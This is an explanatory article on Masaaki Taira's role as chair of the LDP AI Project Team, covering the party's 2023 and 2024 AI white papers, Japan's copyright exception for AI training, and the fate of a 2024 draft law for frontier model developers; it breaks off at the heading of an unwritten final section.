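# Masaaki Taira's AI policy views as chair of the LDP AI Project Team

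## Taira's digital policy roles and how the project team worked

Masaaki Taira (born 1967) is a Japanese politician who has sat in the House of Representatives, the lower house of Japan's parliament, since 2005. He belongs to the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has governed Japan for most of the time since 1955. In early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, the party set up a Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs, with Taira as chair. This LDP AI Project Team published white papers in April 2023 and April 2024 that shaped the government's approach to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. Taira then served as digital minister for a year, and by spring 2026 he was again running policy groups inside the party.

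Much of the team's work concerned how strictly the state should regulate AI companies. Soft law consists of guidelines and standards that companies follow voluntarily, while hard law imposes binding legal duties, usually backed by penalties. Which is appropriate depends partly on the AI system. A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is trained on broad data and can be adapted by developers to many tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models at a given time. In its 2024 paper, the team favored soft law for nearly everything and a minimum of hard law for the riskiest models.

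### From the produce market to the digital ministry

Before entering politics, Taira ran his family's fruit and vegetable wholesale company in Tokyo's Ota Market. He graduated in law from Waseda University in 1989 and became the company's third president in November 1996, according to his official Digital Agency profile, *TAIRA Masaaki*. In *Masaaki Taira, Member of the House of Representatives*, an interview with the student newspaper Gakusei Shinbun while he was minister, he traced his interest in politics to a financial crisis that his company could not have overcome alone. Through the Junior Chamber, an association of young business leaders, he organised public debates between election candidates, first in Ota ward in 2000 and then, as the Tokyo chamber's president in 2003, in all 17 single-seat constituencies of the city's 23 wards. Listening to the candidates, he concluded that too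 many politicians were former bureaucrats or the heirs of political families, with little business sense. In 2005 he applied through the LDP's open recruitment and won Tokyo's 4th district.

He went on to junior government posts at the economy ministry and then at the Cabinet Office, where he was twice a state minister, the rank just below minister. The Milken Institute's speaker biography, *Masaaki Taira*, lists his portfolios in one of those terms as IT policy, administrative reform, disaster management and space. As the vice-minister responsible for digital matters, he pressed four proposals: wider use of the My Number card (the identity card tied to each resident's personal number), cloud computing as the government's default, common standards, and a central office to direct digitalisation. He told Gakusei Shinbun that he did so because Japanese organisations run on individual ability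 and teamwork and had never standardised their procedures, which software requires. He also told the paper that he had achieved all four. The central office did open, as the Digital Agency, in September 2021, and Taira later ran it, but a good part of the credit belongs to Yoshihide Suga, the prime minister at the time, who had made the agency his flagship reform.

Within the party, Taira has worked through project teams. In a talk in Tokyo on 26 April 2026, he said he had launched teams on web3 (services built on blockchains, which are shared ledgers without a central keeper) in 2022, generative AI in 2023, cybersecurity and fusion energy in 2024, and AI with blockchain-based finance in 2026. PR Times' *Former Digital Minister Masaaki Taira* (2026), a machine-generated English summary of the event organiser's press release, is the source for this list. He also said the party creates a new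 technology team every year, but the list has no entry for 2025, most of which he spent as a minister.

His term in the cabinet ran from 1 October 2024 to 21 October 2025, according to *Masaaki Taira*, a copy of his Wikipedia entry. Two pages from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan support the months but not the exact days. *TAIRA Masaaki* lists him as digital minister in the cabinet of November 2024, and *MATSUMOTO Hisashi* shows his successor taking over in October 2025. Taira told the student newspaper that the AI team started in January 2023, while the team's own white paper gives 3 February. Both could be right if the party decided on the team in January and it first met in February.

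| Date | Post | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 1996 | President of the family wholesale company | Digital Agency |
| January 2003 | President, Junior Chamber International Tokyo | Digital Agency |
| September 2005 | Member of the House of Representatives | *Masaaki Taira*; the Digital Agency has August |
| 2022 | Chair, LDP web3 project team | PR Times |
| January or February 2023 | Chair, LDP AI Project Team | Gakusei Shinbun for January |
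| October 2024 to October 2025 | Minister for Digital Transformation, also in charge of cybersecurity and of administrative and regulatory reform | Prime Minister's Office of Japan |
| Spring 2026 | Head, LDP National Cybersecurity Strategy Headquarters; deputy head, Digital Society headquarters; chair, AI and web3 subcommittee; deputy chair, on-chain finance team | PR Times |

### How a team's paper becomes party policy

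An LDP project team is a group of the party's members of parliament who meet on a single subject, question officials and outside experts, and write proposals. It has no power to make law. The title page of the LDP's *Recommendations Project Team on Next-Generation AI and On-Chain Finance Vision* (2026) lists the team under the Headquarters for the Promotion of a Digital Society, which is under the Policy Research Council, the body through which the party settles its policies.

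Taira chaired the AI team, but others helped write its papers and sometimes spoke for it. Akihisa Shiozaki, another LDP member of parliament and the team's executive director, presented its proposals at a Tokyo conference in the summer of 2023, according to a translated news item in nishio's *We won't build the Battleship Yamato anymore*. A working group of outside lawyers did part of the drafting. One member, Hiroyuki Sanbe, says in *AI White Paper* (2023), a notice from his law firm, that the first white paper includes the group's recommendations. The white papers are therefore evidence of what the team agreed to publish, but only weak evidence of Taira's own views.

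A full draft of the first paper, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023) ("AI White Paper"), is dated 30 March 2023, about eight weeks after the team's first meeting. The file of the final summary, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), is dated 13 April. The Policy Research Council then had to approve the text before it became the party's position. Taira announced the approval on social media, in a post that nishio preserves in translation, writing that his AI and web3 papers "are now LDP policies!" On 9 May the two teams handed both papers to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida at his office.

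Taira has since said that investors would do well to learn the timing of this sequence. February and March are the time to introduce ideas. Teams finish their papers by late April, before the Golden Week holidays, and the party incorporates them into a growth strategy around the end of May. The government publishes its own strategy two to three weeks later, and he told the 2026 audience that anyone can read the information by then.

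The early stages of the LDP's digital policymaking happen largely behind closed doors. In 2023 the party appointed people in their twenties as "reverse mentors" to its politicians, and some of them reviewed its digital policy meetings. In *デジタル社会推進本部の組織及び運営に関する提言*, their proposals for running the LDP's Digital Society headquarters, they liked the access to experts and that junior members could argue with senior ones. They complained that the party hardly ever published the meeting papers and that good discussion stayed inside the ruling party. They accepted that frank debate required some secrecy, but asked for degrees of it instead of a blanket rule. The AI team was more open than this criticism suggests. It published the dates, topics and speakers of its hearings, and Taira's own website carries the draft of 30 March 2023, still marked "strictly confidential".

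### Who spoke to the team

The team held seven hearings before the April 2023 paper. Yutaka Matsuo, a University of Tokyo professor who has advised both the party and the government on AI, spoke at the second, on 17 February. His slides, Matsuo Lab's *AIの進化と日本の戦略* (2023) ("The Evolution of AI and Japan's Strategy"), introduced the politicians to the scaling law, the finding that a language model keeps improving as its developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and Matsuo put the cost of training it at between several hundred million and several billion yen. By 2022 Google had a model with 540 billion parameters. Matsuo called the contest a war of scale, which implied that a country short of computing power would struggle to take part.

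The white paper opens with answers from Matsuo and two other experts to a question about the impact of large language models. Matsuo expected effects on almost all white-collar work. Kazuto Ataka of Keio University predicted an endless supply of machine-made content, and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Computer Science Laboratories considered the change as significant as the invention of the combustion engine and the internet.

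An annex to the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024) gives a full record of the following year, listing 33 meetings from 10 April 2023 to 21 March 2024; a version of the list that runs into April has 34. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was the first guest. He met Kishida on the same day, and Seiji Kihara, then deputy chief cabinet secretary, attended that meeting. Kihara (2023) wrote in *せいじ便り 94号*, a newsletter to his supporters, that the government thought it important to hear from developers directly. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke to the team on 4 December 2023, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, on 7 March 2024.

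At least one company or business association spoke at 23 of the team's 33 meetings, central government bodies at 14, and researchers from universities or public institutes at 8. OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business each spoke twice, and Microsoft and Meta once each. Japanese companies that spoke included NEC, SoftBank, NTT, Fujitsu, two of the largest banks, two insurers and a number of start-ups. Several towns and cities described how their staff used chatbots. The speaker list contains no trade union, consumer group or organisation of artists or authors, and nobody on it represented the white-collar workers whose jobs Matsuo expected to change. When the team discussed copyright on 13 March 2024, the speakers were officials, researchers and a company.

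The list of speakers shows whom the team heard, but not who persuaded the members or what they heard in private, so it does not establish that the companies wrote the policy. Still, the list fits what Taira says he learned. He told Gakusei Shinbun that the team's work had identified a need for more specialised AI chips, a domestic model strong in Japanese, datasets to offset the biases of foreign systems, better training for people and stronger data centres. Apart from bias, these are problems of supply, which one would expect cloud providers, chipmakers and computer scientists to raise.

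Warnings about extreme risk were less prominent. Bengio, who by then was arguing publicly that advanced AI could escape human control, spoke to the team alongside Matsuo at a session on government policy for advanced systems. The session took place five weeks before the date of the 2024 paper, which mentions such warnings. The working group's volunteers had presented their draft law for developers of the most powerful models three weeks before the session, so Bengio's talk cannot have prompted the draft.

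### From party paper to national policy

"When I create a PT [project team], it almost becomes national policy," Taira said in his April 2026 talk, in the wording of the PR Times summary. The LDP has also described its own AI work as influential in government. In the *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* (14 December 2023), a set of urgent recommendations on AI safety, the party's Digital Society headquarters credited the first white paper and related work with speeding up the government's whole AI effort, including the international talks that Kishida launched through the G7. The 2024 paper went further, calling its predecessor the "big bang" of Japanese AI and reporting that the government had carried out most of its proposals.

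The Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), a government body that works on evaluating AI safety, is probably his best example. The party asked for action on safety in December 2023, and the government set up the institute in February 2024. Even here, the idea was hardly the team's alone, since Britain and the United States had announced their own institutes in November 2023.

The government's AI Strategy Council is harder to credit to the team. It first met on 11 May 2023, two days after Kishida received the white paper. His office must have been preparing the council while the paper was still going through the party, because no government could assemble a prime minister, several cabinet ministers and a panel of experts in two days. The two efforts also drew on some of the same people. The Cabinet Office's minutes of the first meeting, *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), list eight outside members.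 They included Matsuo, who took the chair; Kitano, whom the white paper quotes; and Jun Okada, a lawyer who later helped write the working group's draft law. Another member, the disinformation researcher Shinichi Yamaguchi, spoke at one of the team's hearings in June 2023, and Sakura Internet, a cloud company whose head was also a member, presented at another in March 2024.

The politicians overlap as well. Hideki Murai, the aide to Kishida who set out the issues at the council's first meeting, is secretary-general of the on-chain finance team of 2026. Kihara, who sat in on the Altman meeting, chairs it. On 20 May 2025 Taira, as minister, accepted that year's proposals from the party's digital headquarters, as noted in the Digital Agency's *We received a proposal on "Digital Nippon 2025"* (2025). Because the same few people move between party and cabinet, it is hard to tell in any given case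 whether the team persuaded the government or wrote down what the government already meant to do. Taira's remark makes most sense as a description of how this group works. He picks subjects on which the prime minister's office wants a policy, and his teams supply one in time for the June deadline.

The LDP continued its AI policy work in 2026. In April, it prepared a proposal for the government's revised AI Basic Plan that called for 1 trillion yen of AI investment over five years and more than 3,000 new experts, according to Asia Business Daily's *LDP to Invest 1 Trillion Yen in AI Development Over 5 Years*, which relays a Kyodo news agency report. The subcommittee that Taira chairs produced the LDP's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) the same month.

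The 2024 white paper called for a minimal legal framework for very high-risk models, based on ideas in the working group's draft, which included fines and criminal penalties. But the AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in 2025 while Taira was in the cabinet, has no penalties for developers.

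## The 2023 and 2024 white papers: making Japan "the world's most AI-friendly country"

The act imposes no penalties, and in that respect it is closer to Japan's policy before 2023 than to the one Taira's team proposed in its first white paper. That paper dealt mostly with industry, and its legal proposals followed from a rather bleak view of the state of Japanese AI.

### Starting from behind

In its March 2023 draft, the team called foundation models a possible trigger for new economic growth, but thought that Japan lagged in AI and was unlikely to produce a competitive foundation model of its own in the short term. Matsuo's figures on the cost of scale, which the members had heard in February, support this view. The team therefore advised building on foreign models for now, while the state funded the basic research capability, computing power and Japanese-language data that a later domestic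 effort would need.

The shortage of data may be harder to fix than the shortage of chips, which a country can buy if it has the money and is willing to wait. There is less text in Japanese than in English, as the team noted in a chart annexed to the 2024 paper. Much of the Japanese text is also on paper that machines cannot read. The team also wanted the government to adopt the new AI tools early, which would give suppliers a first customer and more cautious organisations an example to copy.

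The LDP's 2024 paper explained more fully why Japan should pay for a domestic AI capability even if foreign models are good enough to build on. The team argued that a country without its own research would adopt AI late, lose ground in industries where it is now strong, and miss the business of supplying AI to others. It would also be unable to look inside the systems it depends on. This last reason seems the best, since cheap access to a foreign model doesn't solve that problem.

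### New laws and faster deregulation

The team broke with the government's policy on regulation, which had relied on soft law. According to a timeline from CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, the Cabinet Office issued its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in March 2019, and the communications ministry added guidelines on using AI that August. The economy ministry followed with a report on AI governance in 2021 and guidelines for applying the principles in 2022. The team no longer thought soft law sufficient and named three areas in which the government should study legislation: national security, serious violations of human rights, and interference in democracy.

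This was a request for study, and the three areas could be broad or narrow, depending on how "serious" is read. The argument behind it was partly commercial. Light rules had made Japan attractive, but the team expected that diverging from Western rules would soon cost more than it gained. Presumably the cost would fall on companies that built products to loose domestic standards and then had to rebuild them for export.

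The weakness of this argument is that there was no single set of Western rules to follow. A year later the team itself described the European Union as moving towards comprehensive legislation and the United States as relying on voluntary commitments and existing law. By then the G7 had agreed on common principles through the Hiroshima AI Process, which began under Japan's presidency, and had let each member choose between legislation and self-regulation. Japan could stay aligned with its allies without passing a law, so the commercial case for hard law was weaker than it had been in 2023.

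The same 2023 paper called for faster deregulation. This was mostly compatible with its request for new laws, because the rules to be loosened were older ones that happened to obstruct AI, and the new laws would deal with a few grave harms. The two aims can still conflict within one field, such as medicine. In 2024 the team asked the government to clarify the rules that restrict medical AI services, so that companies would not hold back. It also asked whether medical law needed revision, because a malfunction could do so much damage. Both requests are reasonable, but one has to come first, and the team did not decide which.

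A bill described in the government's draft AI Basic Plan of 2026 shows one way to combine them. The bill would let companies pass personal data to others without consent if the data were used only for AI development that counts as producing statistics. Companies that broke the conditions would face financial penalties.

### Had the government carried out the 2023 proposals?

The team wrote in the body of the 2024 paper that most of its earlier proposals had been realised, but in a chart three pages later it described most of them as "realised or under way". The chart is more accurate, as four of the main proposals show.

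| Proposal in 2023 | What the government did | Position in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A central body for AI policy | AI Strategy Team, 24 April 2023; AI Strategy Council, 11 May 2023 | Done, though the team wanted a stronger secretariat |
| More computing power | Subsidies for data centres; GENIAC, a programme to support model developers, from 2 February 2024 | Under way |
| Japanese-language data | Action plan on supplying training data, presented to the team on 22 November 2023 | Under way; the team asked for a new scheme to release public data |
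| Study of legislation | AI Guidelines for Business, voluntary guidance for developers, providers and business users, 19 April 2024 | No statute; the team again asked for minimum hard law for the riskiest models |

The government moved fastest on the central body, setting up a Strategy Team of officials from several ministries and a Strategy Council to provide outside advice. The council's members issued a tentative summary of the issues fifteen days after their first meeting. According to an English outline from the Cabinet Office, ministries were to make policy around the two bodies. The government then included generative AI in its wider science planning. Digital Watch's *Japan's draft Integrated Innovation Strategy 2023* describes a draft in which the government promised to strengthen domestic development while addressing copyright infringement and leaks of confidential information.

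The white paper probably had little influence on the Strategy Team or the council. The Strategy Team's first meeting was due on 24 April, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Government Establishes 'AI Strategy Team' to Respond to ChatGPT Spread*, which relays a Yomiuri Shimbun report. Officials could have seen the March draft, so the dates do not rule out influence. But the Cabinet Office briefed Taira's team about the council on the day the council first met, which suggests that officials were running the project and keeping the party informed.

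Timing explains even more of the Hiroshima AI Process. Japan's turn to hold the G7 presidency came in 2023, and the leaders were due in Hiroshima six months after the release of ChatGPT. Any Japanese prime minister would have needed something to propose on AI. The team may have made Kishida more ambitious, but he hardly needed its paper in order to act.

Its claim is stronger on computing power, since chairing the G7 did not oblige Japan to subsidise data centres. According to slides that Matsuo Lab prepared for the council in 2024, public spending on computing was more than 40 billion yen in fiscal 2023, and the state paid between a third and a half of major operators' costs. The government's AI budget for 2024 was about 164 billion yen, up 44% in a year. Matsuo concluded that Japan had kept making the best available moves, though as chair of the council he was partly assessing his own work.

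Some of the new support also relied on computers Japan already had. A national institute let language model developers reserve 40 to 80 nodes of its ABCI system for up to 60 days, according to the science ministry (MEXT) presentation *How AI will transform Science, Technology and Innovation* (2024). Researchers were adapting Fugaku, a supercomputer designed largely for simulation, to train large language models.

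### The "AI-friendly" strategy of 2024

The 2024 paper is more optimistic about domestic models. Several Japanese companies and research institutes had released their own language models during the year, and developers were getting good results from smaller models and from combinations of models. The team wanted Japan to keep trying to catch up with the large American systems while backing these cheaper approaches. It favoured fields where Japanese industry is strong, such as cars, robots and materials, and others that matter for national security, such as medicine, finance and farming.

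The team used "AI-friendly" to describe the country that best understands AI and where AI is easiest to develop and use. Much of the strategy is ordinary industrial policy. The team proposed financial support for data centres, an expanded ABCI and a successor to Fugaku that would be good at AI as well as simulation. It cited a forecast that Japanese demand for servers and storage would grow by 15.8% a year, compared with 12.9% worldwide, and reach about 1 trillion yen in 2030. Its proposals for users were subsidies to help small companies buy AI tools, a tax break on income from AI software, and chief AI officers in a wide range of organisations.

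The more interesting claim is that safety and competitiveness support each other. On this reasoning, clear rules and safer systems make organisations more willing to use AI. Their use produces data and shows developers what customers need. Developers then build better systems, including better safety technology, and adoption rises again.

This is partly convincing. A hospital that does not know whether a chatbot breaks the law will probably not buy one, and a clear rule, even a fairly strict one, may be better for sales than a vague one. But only one of the four obstacles to adoption that the team listed was worry about risk and regulation. Safety policy does little about the other three, which were that organisations did not know what AI could do, had nobody in place to introduce it, or found the available services inadequate.

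The argument is also weaker for developers than for users. A test that delays a release hurts the developer immediately, while competitors share the benefit of greater public trust. That is a reason to make such tests compulsory, so that careful companies are not at a disadvantage, but it also means that minimising risk and maximising benefit can conflict, at least in the short run. The team wrote of doing both together and did not say how much of one it would give up for the other.

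### Copyright: is training really free?

Taira himself has made the "AI-friendly" claim most directly when discussing copyright. As minister, he told Gakusei Shinbun that Japan acts when an AI system's output infringes copyright but does not regulate training. He said this policy had made Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world. His project team had set that goal in April 2024, about six months before he took office.

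His account relies on Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, in force since 2019. It allows anyone to use a copyrighted work without permission, to the extent necessary, if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it or to let others enjoy them. Data analysis is a standard example. AI training normally qualifies because a developer who copies a million drawings to extract statistical patterns is not copying them for anyone to enjoy. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, given the type and purpose of the work and how the developer uses it.

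The proviso's scope was in dispute. In December 2023 the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright, listed the open questions, including training on pirated copies and getting around technical measures that block copying. A subcommittee of the agency's advisory council answered some of them in March 2024 in *AIと著作権に関する考え方について* ("On AI and Copyright"). The guidance does not bind the courts, and the subcommittee expected to revise it as cases accumulated.

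A summary of the guidance on Taira's website lists several limits on training with copyrighted works. Article 30-4 does not cover extra training meant to make a model reproduce the creative expression in the training works. It may also not cover training on one creator's works alone if the aim is to reproduce creative expression that those works share. The article does not cover copying that competes with the existing or potential market for a database sold for analysis. A company that knowingly trains on pirated material is more likely to be liable as the infringer.

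Taira is therefore right about the ordinary case, in which a developer trains a general model on a broad range of material. But his version oversimplifies the law, because some training requires permission whatever the model later produces. The agency's Copyright Division evidently thought people needed help with the distinction, and in July 2024 it issued a checklist of steps that developers and users could take to reduce their risks and that rights holders could take to protect their rights.

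In the summary, creators complain that developers use their work without permission, that pirated copies end up in the training data, and that AI could produce infringing material in bulk. Business was happier with the draft guidance, which the Japan Association of New Economy (2024) called extremely useful. The association wanted Japan to make the most of Article 30-4 and hoped for a cycle in which creators make good work, developers train on it, and both gain.

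The lawyer Matsushita (2025) gives the fullest reply to the creators in *機械学習への著作権法30条の4の適用について*, an article on how Article 30-4 applies to machine learning. Matsushita argues that no human perceives the works during training, so there can be no purpose of enjoyment, even when the developer wants the model to output similar expression. Matsushita also reads the proviso as covering only losses in the owner's market for uses such as data analysis. The article adds that disputes arise when an output resembles an existing work, and owners can sue at that point, so they lose nothing by not challenging the training. Matsushita's view is closer to Taira's position than the official guidance is.

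This may be a correct reading of the statute, but it is an incomplete answer to creators. An illustrator can lose commissions to a model trained on her drawings even if the model never produces a picture close enough to infringe, and suing over outputs will not help her. News publishers have a similar problem, and in an article on generative AI and the media, Narihara of Kyushu University treats how they should share in the profits as unresolved. The 2024 white paper offered little on this point. It praised the decision to keep the existing law and asked the government to publicise the guidance and encourage the two sides to talk.

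Taira himself went further in October 2025, after users filled Sora 2, OpenAI's new app for generating short videos, with Japanese anime characters. Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025) reports that the Cabinet Office asked OpenAI on 6 October to prevent copyright infringement. Six days later, Taira said on television that the government wanted OpenAI to get copyright owners' approval in advance instead of waiting for them to object. According to The Japan Times (2025), he also wanted a way to pay owners whose characters appeared and to delete material at their request.

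His demands concerned what users could generate, so they do not contradict his view of training. But prior approval is a stronger protection than suing over an infringing video after it has spread. Taira requested prior approval but did not order it. Sekiguchi (2025) reported in *Japan backlash pushes OpenAI to scrap Sora's opt-out model over anime lookalikes* that OpenAI was already changing the design by 7 October. Public anger therefore probably did more than Taira's television appearance to bring about the change.

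The government has since looked for voluntary ways to help content owners. In December 2025, its study group on intellectual property and AI discussed a draft voluntary code for companies on protecting intellectual property and being open about how AI systems use it. The 2026 draft plan adds payments to content owners and advice for people whose rights AI has infringed. It does not propose narrowing Article 30-4.

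### Use and investment in 2026

Friendly rules have not yet made Japan a leading user of AI. In the 2026 draft plan, the government admits that Japan fell further behind growing economies in AI use and private investment up to 2025. The draft would succeed the first plan, which the cabinet adopted on 23 December 2025. Large companies and research institutions have since been adopting AI quickly, and investment in development is rising. The remaining concern is smaller companies and the regions, which is broadly consistent with the team's 2024 list of obstacles.

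The government has made more progress as a user of AI. Its generative AI service, Gennai, is available to about 180,000 officials. This is the clearest way it has carried out the 2023 proposal that the public sector adopt AI first, though it took about three years. The figure doesn't show how often officials use Gennai or for what.

Most of the large investment figures are still projections. The government expects public and private investment through fiscal 2040 to reach 23.1 trillion yen for industry-specific AI, 10.5 trillion yen for AI that operates in the physical world (mainly robots), and another 68 trillion yen for the semiconductors at the core of such systems. The LDP's 2026 white paper uses a new slogan for the national goal, an "AI-Driven Nation".

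## The 2024 draft law for frontier model developers and what became of it

Taira's team made one serious move towards binding law. In February 2024 five volunteers from its working group presented the outline of a "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI", aimed at developers of frontier models. Four of them, Tonomura, Okada, Maruta and Koyano, were practising lawyers, and the fifth, Naoto Ikegai, was a law professor at Hitotsubashi University. Their Responsible AI draft (2024) has 19 slides and is some way from being a bill. Taira posts it on his website, but neither he nor any other politician is among its authors.

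The press soon attributed the idea to the party. Sugiyama and Komiya, in *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports*, wrote for Reuters that the team would propose a law that year, with penalties for developers such as OpenAI. The team's April white paper was more cautious, asking the government for only the minimum necessary legislation on extremely high-risk models. The team also noted experts' warnings that people could lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as humans. The volunteers had not discussed that danger in their slides and worried mostly that the Japanese government would lack information.

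### How the draft would have worked

The draft began by comparing Japan, which relied on guidelines, with other powers. The European Union had agreed on fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover. China already required safety assessments for services able to sway public opinion, and the US Commerce Department had just proposed compulsory reports on certain deals to train powerful models. The American part of the comparison was rather weak, as the draft partly acknowledged, because President Biden's 2023 executive order bound only federal agencies and the reporting rule was still a proposal.

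Under the draft, the state would first designate "specified AI foundation model developers" according to the scale and purpose of their models. The authors did not mean to cover small models or start-ups, according to Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working draft of a Basic Law* (2024), a law firm's summary. Each designated developer would have seven duties:

1. Test its AI in especially high-risk areas, using its own staff and outsiders (for example by red teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour).
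2. Share information about risks with other companies and the government.
3. Invest in cybersecurity to protect unreleased weights (a model's parameters).
4. Encourage third parties to find and report vulnerabilities.
5. Adopt ways of telling users when generative AI is in use.
6. Publish what its AI can do and where it falls short.
7. Promote research on the risks AI poses to society.

These duties come from eight commitments that 15 companies had given the US government. They were hard to object to because several of the largest developers had already promised to carry them out. The draft omits the eighth, to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, which an inspector could hardly have checked.

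The law would have stated the duties only in general terms. Companies or their trade associations would then have written standards setting the details, such as how often to test and how well to guard the weights. The proposal cited the technical standards behind the EU's AI rules and Japan's law on the transparency of digital platforms as examples of this approach, known as co-regulation. Co-regulation suits a technology that changes quickly, but because only a handful of companies build frontier models, those writing the standards could have been largely the same companies that had to meet them.

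Developers would report regularly to the state, or to a third party such as Japan AISI, on their compliance. The state would review the reports, consulting outside stakeholders if it wished, and publish its assessment. In some cases it would ask for corrections. If a developer breached its duties or an incident occurred, officials could demand further reports and inspect its premises.

Fines or criminal penalties came last, and the slides are inconsistent about which breaches they would cover. One slide applies them to breaches of the reporting duty and of orders, while the summary applies them to breaches of duties in general. Under the narrower version, a developer that skipped its safety tests and admitted it in its report would face no penalty unless it also disobeyed an order.

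The draft explicitly left many of the hardest choices for later. It set no threshold, though it listed parameters, training data and general purpose as possible measures. It left open whether developers would have to come forward, whether officials could investigate a company before designating it, and whether the law would cover only models used in services offered in Japan. It also did not specify the size of the fines, the cases that would justify criminal penalties, the starting date, or whether developers would have to publish their reports.

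### Would it have worked on foreign developers?

Two scenarios were given to justify the law. In one, something goes wrong with a frontier model from a large American company. The company has been giving Japan some information voluntarily, but it now deals first with American and European regulators, who have legal powers over it. The Japanese government gets less information and gets it later, and the harm may spread.

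The law would probably have helped here. Officials could easily have identified the company, and before the emergency they would already have had its regular reports on the model's abilities and safety tests. Once the emergency began, they could have demanded a further report, with a penalty for refusing. The company would probably also have had a Japanese subsidiary and customers it did not want to lose.

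Still, the draft would have required developers to answer Japanese officials, but not before other regulators. A developer with too few experts on the fault to answer everyone at once would be inclined to first satisfy the regulator that could fine it 7% of turnover, and the draft had no figure for Japan's fines. Japanese officials could visit an office in Tokyo, but they would need American help to search a laboratory in California.

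In the other scenario, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process offers a service in Japan built on its own frontier model. The government knows nothing about the model's specifications, training data or security, and can hardly assess the risk. Here the mechanism might have failed at designation, because officials would have needed to know roughly how large the model was, which they did not know. A notification duty would shift the burden to the company, but a company with no staff or assets in Japan could ignore the duty, the order that followed and the fine.

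The law would at least have given the government formal grounds for calling the company non-compliant, which might have warned off some customers. To stop the service, the government would have needed powers over the businesses that distribute or host it, and the draft contained none. The government's AI Strategy Team noticed this gap. In *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), a May paper on possible AI rules, it wanted to examine measures that would apply when companies provide or use a model whose developer does not comply.

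Something close to this scenario happened in January 2025, when a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek drew wide attention in Japan. In CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, Hiroki Habuka describes the model as small, so it might well have fallen below a threshold based on size. DeepSeek had also released the weights, and many Japanese technology companies began developing and offering adapted versions. The draft would have placed no duties on those companies unless they counted as frontier developers. The government responded on 6 February with an advisory to its own ministries.

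### What the companies wanted

BSA, an association of software companies, published its recommendations on the draft on 11 April 2024, the same date as the white paper, so they probably came too late to shape the paper. In the notice introducing them, *Japan* (2024), BSA praised the team's leadership and its efforts to promote responsible AI.

Individual companies disagreed about regulation at a government hearing that September, according to the minutes, *第4回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024). Google wanted the government to apply existing laws, regulate particular uses of AI and legislate only to fill gaps. Meta argued that risk depends on use, and that the original developer should not be held responsible for harm caused by a business that misuses the model. NTT, the Japanese telecoms company, wanted to start with soft law and base legislation on actual cases of harm, arguing that too much prevention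 would stifle innovation.

Microsoft, on the other hand, asked for hard law. It proposed that developers notify the government of very high-risk models, with a threshold based on the amount of computing used in training. Data-centre operators would check that developers had given notice, and would themselves need licences, which goes further than anything in the draft.

NTT's approach makes sense for fraud or copyright infringement, where cases are common and each does limited damage. It is much less suitable for a rare disaster, because the first case may be the one the law needed to prevent. When a member asked about rules for AI far beyond human intelligence, Google's representative replied that there was no consensus on what counts as AGI and that research into models' abilities should come first.

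### From the study group to the AI Promotion Act

The Strategy Team's May 2024 paper described a mechanism much like the draft's. A law would set the basic duties, and officials and companies would write the details together at a body such as Japan AISI. But the team left open whether such a law was needed and passed the question to a new study group.

The group first met on 2 August 2024. Three of the draft's five authors were directly involved in the process. Ikegai and Tonomura were members of the group, and Okada sat on the AI Strategy Council above it. According to the minutes, *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), Prime Minister Kishida gave the members four principles: balancing risk and innovation, flexibility, compatibility with international rules, and proper use of AI by government. He wanted guidelines as the base.

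One member, whom the minutes do not name, proposed that model developers report major incidents and report regularly on their risk management, and that the state monitor them. This proposal resembles the draft law, although the same member wanted restraint in making new law. Another warned that rules stricter than America's would remove the advantage of developing AI in Japan. A member who had explained the voluntary guidelines to foreign companies recalled that the companies changed the subject when they heard there was no penalty.

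The group published a draft report in December 2024 and received 4,557 comments, of which 340 came from 38 organisations, according to the secretariat's summary of the consultation (2025). In the final version, *中間とりまとめ* (2025) ("Interim Report"), the group concluded that the state should regulate by law only where it could not expect voluntary efforts to work. The members accepted that penalties make rules easier to enforce, but they feared that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that a new rule would make them hold back research and services more than necessary. This concern is fair for Japanese companies in general, but it hardly applies to a law aimed at a few frontier developers, most of them foreign.

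The report also contains some evidence for stricter rules. In a survey it cites, only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules were enough to make AI safe to use, and 77% thought AI needed regulation. The study group listed the main risks from AI beside the existing laws that deal with them, and for loss of control over AGI it entered "none". This was a gap in the law by the group's own test, but the group made no specific proposal to fill it. Taira's team had mentioned the same danger ten months earlier.

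The cabinet sent a bill to parliament on 28 February 2025, according to *AI新法を読み解く* by Fukuoka (2025), a lawyer on the study group. Parliament passed it on 28 May, and all of it was in force by 1 September. In substance, only Article 7 of the 28 articles addresses companies, according to a newsletter on Japan's AI legislation by One Asia Lawyers Group (2026). Under that article of the AI Promotion Act (2025), businesses that develop, provide or use AI "must cooperate" with government measures. The government is to issue guidelines, study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and give guidance and advice.

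The Act therefore covers far more companies than the draft would have and requires much less of each. In the American scenario, officials could now cite a legal duty when they asked the developer for information, but they could not punish a refusal. The study group had argued that a legal duty has some effect even without a penalty. That is plausible for companies with a reputation to protect in Japan, but much less so for a developer with no presence there.

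### Habuka's explanation of the retreat

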